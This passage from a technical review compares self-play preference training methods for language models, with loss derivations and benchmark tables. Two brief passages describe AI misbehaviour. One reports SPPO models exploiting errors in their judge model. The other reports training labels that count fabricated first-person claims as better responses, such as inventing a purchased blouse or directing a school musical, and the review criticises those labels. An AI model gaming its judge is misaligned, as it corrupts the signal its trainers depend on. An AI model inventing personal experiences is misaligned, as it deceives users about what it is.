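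SPACE and SPIF both assume that every target is better than every generated response. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) describes SPPO, which has no fixed targets. The model writes five responses to a prompt, and PairRM, a judge model with 0.4 billion parameters, estimates each one's win rate against the others. SPPO keeps the highest- and lowest-scoring responses and trains the model to move each one's log-ratio towards (win rate − ½)/λ.

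With λ at 0.001, the target gain is 400 nats for a win rate of 0.9 and 100 nats for a win rate of 0.6. As in SPIF, a response can rarely gain that much, so these targets mostly set how strongly training pushes the response up. An overconfident judge therefore harms training directly. In *S-SPPO*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that PairRM often assigns extreme win rates to responses that mean nearly the same thing. They shrink the win rate towards ½ as similarity increases. At a similarity of 0.95, a win rate of 0.9 becomes 0.52, which reduces the target gain from 400 nats to 20.

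If the judge only names a winner, y, and a loser, y', the SPPO loss on the pair is (r(y) − ½)² + (r(y') + ½)². The SPPO paper contrasts this with DPO and IPO, which can widen the gap without raising the winner's probability. A little algebra shows exactly what SPPO adds to IPO:

$$\big(r(y)-\tfrac12\big)^2+\big(r(y')+\tfrac12\big)^2=\tfrac12\big(r(y)-r(y')-1\big)^2+\tfrac12\big(r(y)+r(y')\big)^2$$

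The first term on the right is half the IPO loss. The second penalises any movement that the two responses share.

The paper compares the three losses over three rounds on Mistral-7B-Instruct. The scores are win rates, corrected for response length, against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of open-ended instructions. The starting model scored 17.11.

| Loss | After one round | After two | After three |
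|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 24.79 | 26.89 | 28.53 |
| DPO | 23.81 | 24.23 | 22.30 |
| IPO | 23.78 | 21.08 | 20.06 |

SPPO kept improving while the other two declined, but the October 2024 version of the paper does not plot likelihoods for SPPO and DPO. It bases its claim about the winner's probability on the form of the losses and earlier observations of DPO. The settings also make the shared-movement term weak. If both responses lose 20 nats at λ = 0.001, the term adds only 0.0008 to a loss of about 0.5. Other differences, such as SPPO's use of graded win rates, may therefore explain more of its advantage.

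### Whether separate losses cause the gains

No published ablation of SPACE or SPIF isolates the effect of keeping the target's reward from falling. SPACE differs from SPIN at λ = 0.1 in three ways: it scores the responses separately, corrects for stale samples, and uses the raw log-ratio, as if λ were 1. The last change alone could matter a great deal. In the two-parameter example, raising SPIN's λ to 1 reduces the target's loss of log-probability at a margin of 5 from 25 nats to 2.5, without separate scoring. The SPACE paper reports no run of SPIN at λ = 1.

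SPIF's ablations vary c and the extra penalty, and changing either one affects how far the model moves as well as what happens to the target response. The comparison between NCA and InfoNCA is a closer test of absolute against relative rewards, but it covers ordinary preference training rather than self-play.

Of these methods, SPACE has the best direct support for use when targets are losing probability, because its published curves show the target's reward rising under SPACE and falling under SPIN. The evidence that this rise improves the model is weaker. The SPACE experiments used only 7-billion-parameter models, and the SPIF paper found much smaller gains for SPACE over SPIN than the SPACE paper did on Mistral-7B.

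A cleaner experiment would apply the SPPO identity to SPIN's fixed targets and multiply the shared-movement term by a coefficient κ. At κ = 0 the loss is self-play IPO, and at κ = 1 it has the same form as SPIF's squared losses with targets of ±½. Everything else would stay fixed, with λ near 0.1 so that the term has a noticeable effect. If benchmark scores and held-out target likelihood both rose with κ, that would be good evidence that the benchmark gains come from preventing the shared fall.

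## Changing the reference model, the opponent or the training pairs

Other methods keep a pairwise loss like SPIN's but change the reference model, the opponent that generates the responses, or the training pairs. Most studies of these methods report benchmark scores, but few measure the likelihood of the target responses.

### Ranking three responses with T-SPIN

T-SPIN, from Wang and colleagues, adds a third response to each pair. The initial model writes this response, y₀, once before training. The intended ranking puts the target first, the current round's generated response second and y₀ last. T-SPIN also drops the reference model, so its loss is

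$$L_{\text{T-SPIN}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\ell\!\left(\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_\theta(y'\mid x)}\right)+\omega\,\ell\!\left(\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y'\mid x)}{p_\theta(y_0\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

where ℓ is again the logistic loss. (The paper writes α for λ and β for ω.) The first term compares the target with the generated response, and the second compares the generated response with y₀. Wang and colleagues added the second term because they expect the first to lose its signal as generated responses approach the targets. The responses y₀ never change, so the second comparison should remain useful.

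T-SPIN removes the reference model by changing the opponent's objective. SPIN penalizes the opponent for moving away from the previous model, as measured by KL divergence. T-SPIN instead adds a bonus of λ times the entropy of the opponent's distribution, which measures how varied its responses are. The best opponent distribution for a scoring function c is then proportional to exp(c/λ), so a model can represent it exactly if c = λ log p. The reward is therefore λ times the log-likelihood and ranks responses in the same order as their probabilities. This removes the mismatch between reward and likelihood seen in SPIN.

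The default settings are λ = 1 and ω = 0.1, except that ω is 0 in the first round because the initial model generates both y' and y₀. Training processes three responses per prompt instead of two, but it needs about as much memory as SPIN because it doesn't use a reference model.

Wang and colleagues trained on 50,000 UltraChat examples and averaged the scores on ten benchmarks. The middle row shows their first ablation, which leaves out the second term in every round.

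| Model and method | Start | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, T-SPIN | 38.56 | 39.75 | 42.56 | 42.79 | 43.23 | 43.47 |
| Zephyr-7B, no y₀ term | 38.56 | 39.75 | 39.45 | 41.63 | 41.64 | 41.79 |
| Mistral-7B, T-SPIN | 42.51 | 42.71 | 43.32 | 43.56 | 44.90 | 45.02 |

Unlike SPIN, T-SPIN improved in every round on both models. On Zephyr-7B, almost nine tenths of the gain came from GSM8K, which rose from 25.85 to 40.67, and IFEval, which rose from 2.76 to 31.08. Without the y₀ term, the final average was 1.68 points lower but still above SPIN's best score of 41.14, so the extra comparison explains only part of T-SPIN's lead.

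In the second ablation, Wang and colleagues kept the three responses and put the reference model back. The average score was lower in every round, which they attribute to the mismatch between reward and likelihood. They measured benchmark scores in both ablations, so the results do not show how either change affects the likelihood of the target responses.

### What T-SPIN leaves open

The T-SPIN loss, like SPIN's, depends only on differences between log-likelihoods, so a model can learn to rank the three responses correctly without making the target more likely than it was at the start. Wang and colleagues plotted log-likelihoods for the first three rounds, and targets stayed more likely than generated responses throughout. They discuss this gap but do not establish that the targets themselves became more likely.

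T-SPIN changes which pairs training pushes hardest. With λ = 1, the first term's weight is close to 1 when the target is 30 nats less likely than the generated response, and below 0.007 when the target is 5 nats more likely. SPIN at λ = 0.1 starts every pair at 0.05, regardless of which response is more likely. In the earlier two-parameter example, the target loses 1 nat for every 2 nats by which the gap grows, so it loses 17.5 nats in going from 30 nats less likely than the generated response to 5 nats more likely. A target that starts 10 nats more likely loses almost nothing. Under SPIN, either target would lose 25 nats by the time the margin reached 5.

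Length complicates this because the loss compares total log-likelihoods. A 400-token target at −0.6 nats per token totals −240 nats, while a 100-token generated response at −0.9 totals −90. The target must gain 150 nats relative to the generated response before the pair is correctly ordered, even though the target is already more likely per token. Falling probability is therefore most worth watching for in long targets paired with short generated responses.

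Dropping the reference model also removes a guarantee. Under the assumptions of SPIN's second theorem, the first term of the T-SPIN loss has its minimum at

$$p_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

This follows from the same argument as before, but without the factor p_t at the front of SPIN's formula. If the model already matches the data, the ratio is 1 for every response, and the minimum is a model that gives all responses equal probability. SPIN would leave the matching model unchanged. The table shows the results of exact T-SPIN rounds at λ = 1 for the earlier two-response case, where A makes up 60% of the data.

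| Probability of A | Start | After one round | After two | After three | After four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No y₀ term | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| ω = 0.1 from the second round | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.509 | 0.583 | 0.523 |

Without the y₀ term, the model matches the data after one round and then loses that progress in the next. The y₀ term reduces these swings, but the model then settles between 0.5 and 0.6. The ablation shows a similar pattern on GSM8K, where the version without the term went from 36.20 to 29.89 and then to 38.95 in consecutive rounds. That pattern may have a different cause, because real rounds stop far short of the minimum and a single run can vary that much by chance.

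### Mixing in earlier models

Alami and colleagues call their method α-SPIN. It changes SPIN's reference model to a geometric mixture of the previous model and the initial one:

$$p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)^{\alpha}\,p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)^{1-\alpha}$$

The mixture comes from splitting the opponent's KL penalty into two parts, with weight α on the distance to the previous model and 1 − α on the distance to the initial one. It is simple to implement because the normalising constant cancels in the margin, so the trainer only needs the weighted average of the two models' log-likelihoods for each response. From the second round on, the implicit rewards no longer start at zero, so the formula for adding up rounds does not apply.

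The two weights add up to 1, so α-SPIN redirects the penalty without strengthening it. Repeating the earlier derivation for exact rounds gives

$$e_{t+1}=\Big(\alpha-\frac1\lambda\Big)e_t+(1-\alpha)\,e_0$$

up to a constant for each prompt, where e is the error in log-probability. At λ = 0.1 and α = 0.95, each round multiplies the current error by −9.05, compared with −9 in SPIN, so the mixture does not reduce overshoot. At λ = 5 the rounds converge, but to the wrong place. With α = 0.95, a fifth of the initial model's error remains however many rounds follow, and with α = 0.8 half of it remains. Alami and colleagues saw something similar in practice. Below α = 0.8, their models stayed close to the initial model and their scores barely improved, so they report results only for 0.95.

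α-SPIN also changes the opponent. It can draw generated responses equally from the last h models rather than only the latest, or from all previous models, an approach game theorists call fictitious play. SPIN's released code corresponds to h = 2. When errors are small, each exact SPIN round at λ = 0.1 multiplies the error by about 2.2 with h = 2 and by 9 with h = 1. The overshoot therefore grows more slowly with two opponents, but the errors still shrink only if λ is above 1/2.

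The experiments used Gemma-2B with LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights. The table gives average scores on six benchmarks.

| Opponent | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest model only (h = 1) | 46.63 | 46.57 | 46.69 |
| Last two models (h = 2) | 46.65 | 47.19 | 47.60 |

More than half of the final difference comes from GSM8K, where h = 2 scored 21.23 and h = 1 scored 18.12. The two settings are identical in round 0, when only the initial model exists, but their GSM8K scores differed by 1.13 points in that round, which gives a rough idea of the noise. Charts of scores on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, suggest that the mixed reference helped with humanities and science questions and that fictitious play helped with writing. None of the experiments measured target likelihood.

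### Regularising judged self-play

*RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) adds a similar restraint to SPPO, the judged form of self-play described earlier. Its loss is SPPO's squared loss plus a penalty on the distance between the current model and the fixed initial model. The squared loss still uses the previous round's model as its reference.

They tested several distances between the current and initial models, including both directions of KL divergence. Reverse KL divergence, KL(p_θ ‖ p_θ₀), penalises the current model for writing text that the initial model would rarely write. Forward KL divergence, KL(p_θ₀ ‖ p_θ), penalises it for giving too little probability to text that the initial model often writes. Stronger forward regularisation made responses shorter, while reverse regularisation raised the win rate. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, combining the two, with weights of 0.1 and 0.5, gave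 the best results.

| Method on Mistral-7B-Instruct | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 24.79 | 26.89 | 28.53 |
| RSPO, both KL terms | 23.16 | 27.91 | 35.44 |

The scores are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. Tang and colleagues also ran their own copy of SPPO for nine rounds. It scored highest in the third, at 29.17, so more rounds without regularisation did not bring it level with the regularised version. Regularisation helped less on other models, where scores rose from 38.77 to 43.66 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 50.54 to 51.83 on Gemma-2B.

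Tang and colleagues attribute the decline in SPPO's later rounds to over-optimisation, in which the model exploits errors in the judge. Staying close to the initial model helps because the judge is more reliable on text like that model's own. SPIN has no judge, so this benefit does not directly apply to it. RSPO also has no fixed target responses whose likelihood the team could have tracked.

### Closeness to the initial model

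Both α-SPIN and RSPO keep the current model close to the initial one, which doesn't necessarily keep it close to the targets. SPIN is meant to move the initial model toward the data, so a penalty for moving away from the initial model resists useful changes as well as harmful ones.

Such a penalty may also change very little when a particular target collapses, because the forward KL divergence weights each response by its probability under the initial model. If that model gives a target a log-likelihood of −120, the target's probability is about 10⁻⁵², and a 100-nat drop during training would add only about 10⁻⁵⁰ nats to the divergence. The penalty may still protect the target indirectly, through shared parameters, if the initial model often writes similar text.

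The forward KL penalty equals, up to a constant, the SFT loss on responses sampled from the initial model. Replacing those samples with the dataset's targets gives the SFT anchor from the earlier section, which does act on the target's likelihood.

### Filtering similar pairs

Changing the pairs addresses the interference between similar responses. The CHES score from *Unintentional Unalignment* picks out the pairs most likely to cause it, but the original score depends on response length. For filtering, the researchers therefore replaced its sums of hidden embeddings, S and S', with averages:

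$$\overline{\text{CHES}}=\frac{S\cdot S'}{|y|\,|y'|}-\frac{|S|^2}{|y|^2}$$

Here |y| and |y'| are the lengths in tokens. Scoring a dataset takes one forward pass over it, with no gradients.

In the refusal experiment, training on the lowest-scoring 5% of pairs raised refusal rates more than adding an SFT term did. The team also recorded how the log-likelihood of the preferred responses changed on the training sets, averaged over three runs.

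| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | −59.2 nats | −48.1 nats |
| DPO, filtered pairs | −45.7 nats | −27.7 nats |
| DPO with an SFT term, all pairs | +20.2 nats | +28.6 nats |

Filtering reduced the fall in the preferred refusals' probability but did not prevent it, while the SFT term reversed it. Refusal rates still rose in the filtered runs, so most of the lost probability must have gone to other refusals, which was good enough for that task. SPIN, however, aims to reproduce its target responses, so a trainer who filters pairs should still monitor target likelihood and may also need an anchor.

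The filter kept only 5% of the pairs, which is fewer than 20 because the training set had about 370 prompts. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but refusal rates dropped again when more pairs were kept. On a SPIN dataset of 50,000 pairs, a 15% cut-off would leave 7,500. The right cut-off may be different for SPIN, whose targets come from outside the model. A trainer would also have to rescore the pairs each round, because both the generated responses and the embeddings change.

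An alternative is to keep every target, sample several generated responses for each and train on the one least similar to the target. The selected responses would no longer be ordinary samples from the model, so their gradients would not average to zero at the start of the round. Selection would therefore weaken that protection while adding the protection of less similar pairs, and only a test could show which matters more.

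### Masking shared text

*DRIFT*, by Liao, Song and Lu, keeps similar pairs but leaves the text that the two responses share out of the pairwise loss. This shared text is the longest sequence of tokens that appears in both responses in the same order, with gaps allowed. For example, if the target is "The meeting moved to Friday at noon" and the model writes "The meeting is on Friday at three", the loss compares only "moved to … noon" with "is on … three".

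Masking shared words addresses the interference from them that Yuan and colleagues found in their sentiment experiment. However, the pairwise loss then no longer directly increases the probability of these words in the target response. Their probability can still change through shared parameters.

DRIFT adds a second loss to encourage the model to use the target's words. For each distinct token in the target, it takes the highest probability the model assigns that token at any position in a generated response, and training raises this probability. A summary with the right words in the wrong order can score well, so this loss doesn't keep the likelihood of the whole target from falling.

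Liao and colleagues tested DRIFT on summarisation, using 82,000 examples in Chinese and English. They measured ROUGE-1, which counts the words that a generated summary shares with the target. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, four rounds of DRIFT raised the average score from 44.00 after SFT to 48.74, while SPIN peaked at 46.14. The first round of DRIFT raised the score by 3.29 points to 47.29. Removing masking lowered that result to 46.49, and removing the vocabulary loss lowered it to 46.99, so each part contributed less than a point to the gain.

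ROUGE-1 is more relevant to SPIN's aim than a multiple-choice test because it compares whole generated responses with targets. It also favours DRIFT, since the vocabulary loss directly rewards words from the target. Liao and colleagues did not report target likelihoods, so it is unclear whether masking prevents reward collapse.

### Relabelling pairs and adding noise

Some pairs may have the wrong response marked as preferred. In *Dynamic Noise Preference Optimization* (Yang, Le and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o-mini compared SPIN's generated responses with the dataset's responses and, in each round, rated about 30% of the generated ones as equal or better. The paper's method scores both responses before each round and makes the higher-scoring one the preferred response.

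Relabelling is meant to lower the probability of some dataset responses. A trainer should therefore log swapped and unswapped pairs separately, because an overall average would mix this intended effect with reward collapse.

Relabelling also replaces the dataset's standard for a good response with the judge's. One prompt asks for a review of a recently bought item of clothing. The dataset's response explains that an AI can't buy or review clothes, while the model's response invents a blouse and praises its fit. Yang and colleagues present this as a case where the generated response is better. They also count their trained model's claim to have directed a school musical as an improvement over the SPIN model's response that it can't create a masterpiece. A trainer who wants a model to be honest about being an AI would want the opposite labels.

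The method also adds random noise to the reference model's logits for the dispreferred response and trains the size of the noise to shrink the margin. SPIN's loss depends on this margin, which is zero at the start of every round, so noise can at most double a pair's weight at that point. This contradicts Yang and colleagues' reasoning that a large gap between the two responses leaves SPIN with little gradient from the start. Noise has a larger effect later. At λ = 0.1 and a margin of 5, lowering the dispreferred response's reference log-likelihood by 50 nats would bring the margin back to zero and make the gradient about 75 times stronger.

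That may help a model that has stopped learning, but it does not prevent the target response from losing probability. If the responses in a pair interfere with each other, the stronger gradient could prolong the decline.

Yang and colleagues' method raised Zephyr-7B's average score on six benchmarks from 0.587 to 0.612, while SPIN peaked at 0.596 after its first round and then fell to about 0.586. GPT-4o-mini also preferred their method's responses to SPIN's, but it had supplied the training labels, so the benchmark scores are stronger evidence. In their log-likelihood plots for SPIN, generated responses hardly changed between rounds and stayed far from the targets. They did not report the target responses' likelihood under their own method.

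### Cheaper settings

Four settings need no new loss or model.

| Setting | Cause it addresses | What researchers measured | Likelihood reported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger λ | Overshoot between rounds | Benchmark scores, with λ raised to 5.0 in SPIN's last round | No |
| Lower learning rate | Moving too far in one round | Changes in preferred responses during DPO | Yes |
| Fresher generated responses | Pushing down outdated responses | ROUGE-1 with new rounds or extra epochs in DRIFT | No |
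| Fewer rounds | Losses that add up | Benchmark scores and win rates after each round | No |

A larger λ has the clearest theoretical support, but it also makes the initial gradient larger. Raising λ from 0.1 to 1 multiplies each pair's starting weight by ten, so with plain gradient descent the first steps would be ten times larger unless the trainer lowered the learning rate. RMSProp largely cancels this change in scale, so the same learning rate may still work.

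A lower learning rate limits how far the model moves in a fixed number of steps but does not change the direction of a small step. If the gradient condition predicts that a target will lose probability, a smaller step makes it lose less. In two of the experiments in *Unintentional Unalignment*, on one-token responses and on pairs grouped by CHES score, learning rates of 5 × 10⁻⁸, 1 × 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁷ led to similar results, so lowering the rate within that range did not remove the effect. SPIN's original rates were in this range.

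The evidence on newer responses is mixed. In Liao and colleagues' experiment, three more rounds with new responses raised ROUGE-1 from 47.29 to 48.74, while three more epochs on the first round's responses never raised it above 47.45. Alami and colleagues got better scores when half of the responses came from an older model. The two results may reflect different problems, since new responses reduce the stale push within a round, while older opponents reduce overshoot between rounds. Raising λ would also reduce the overshoot, which might make older opponents unnecessary.

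Training can use fresher responses without generating more of them. For example, a trainer can divide 50,000 prompts into four groups and generate responses for each group just before training on it. With two epochs and batches of 64, each set of responses is then used for about 390 steps, instead of 1,560 if all responses are generated at the start. Tang and colleagues used a similar schedule with three groups, one per round. If the reference model is also reset for each group, each group counts as a separate round when adding up rewards.

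Running fewer rounds limits how much probability targets lose in total but does not fix the cause, and a target can lose most of its probability in the first round, as happened in the Phi-3 log. The best number of rounds also varies, since SPIN performed best after one round in Yang and colleagues' experiment and after three in the T-SPIN paper's run on Zephyr-7B. A trainer who saves a checkpoint after every round can go back to the last one where held-out targets had not lost probability and compare its responses with those of later checkpoints before choosing which to keep.
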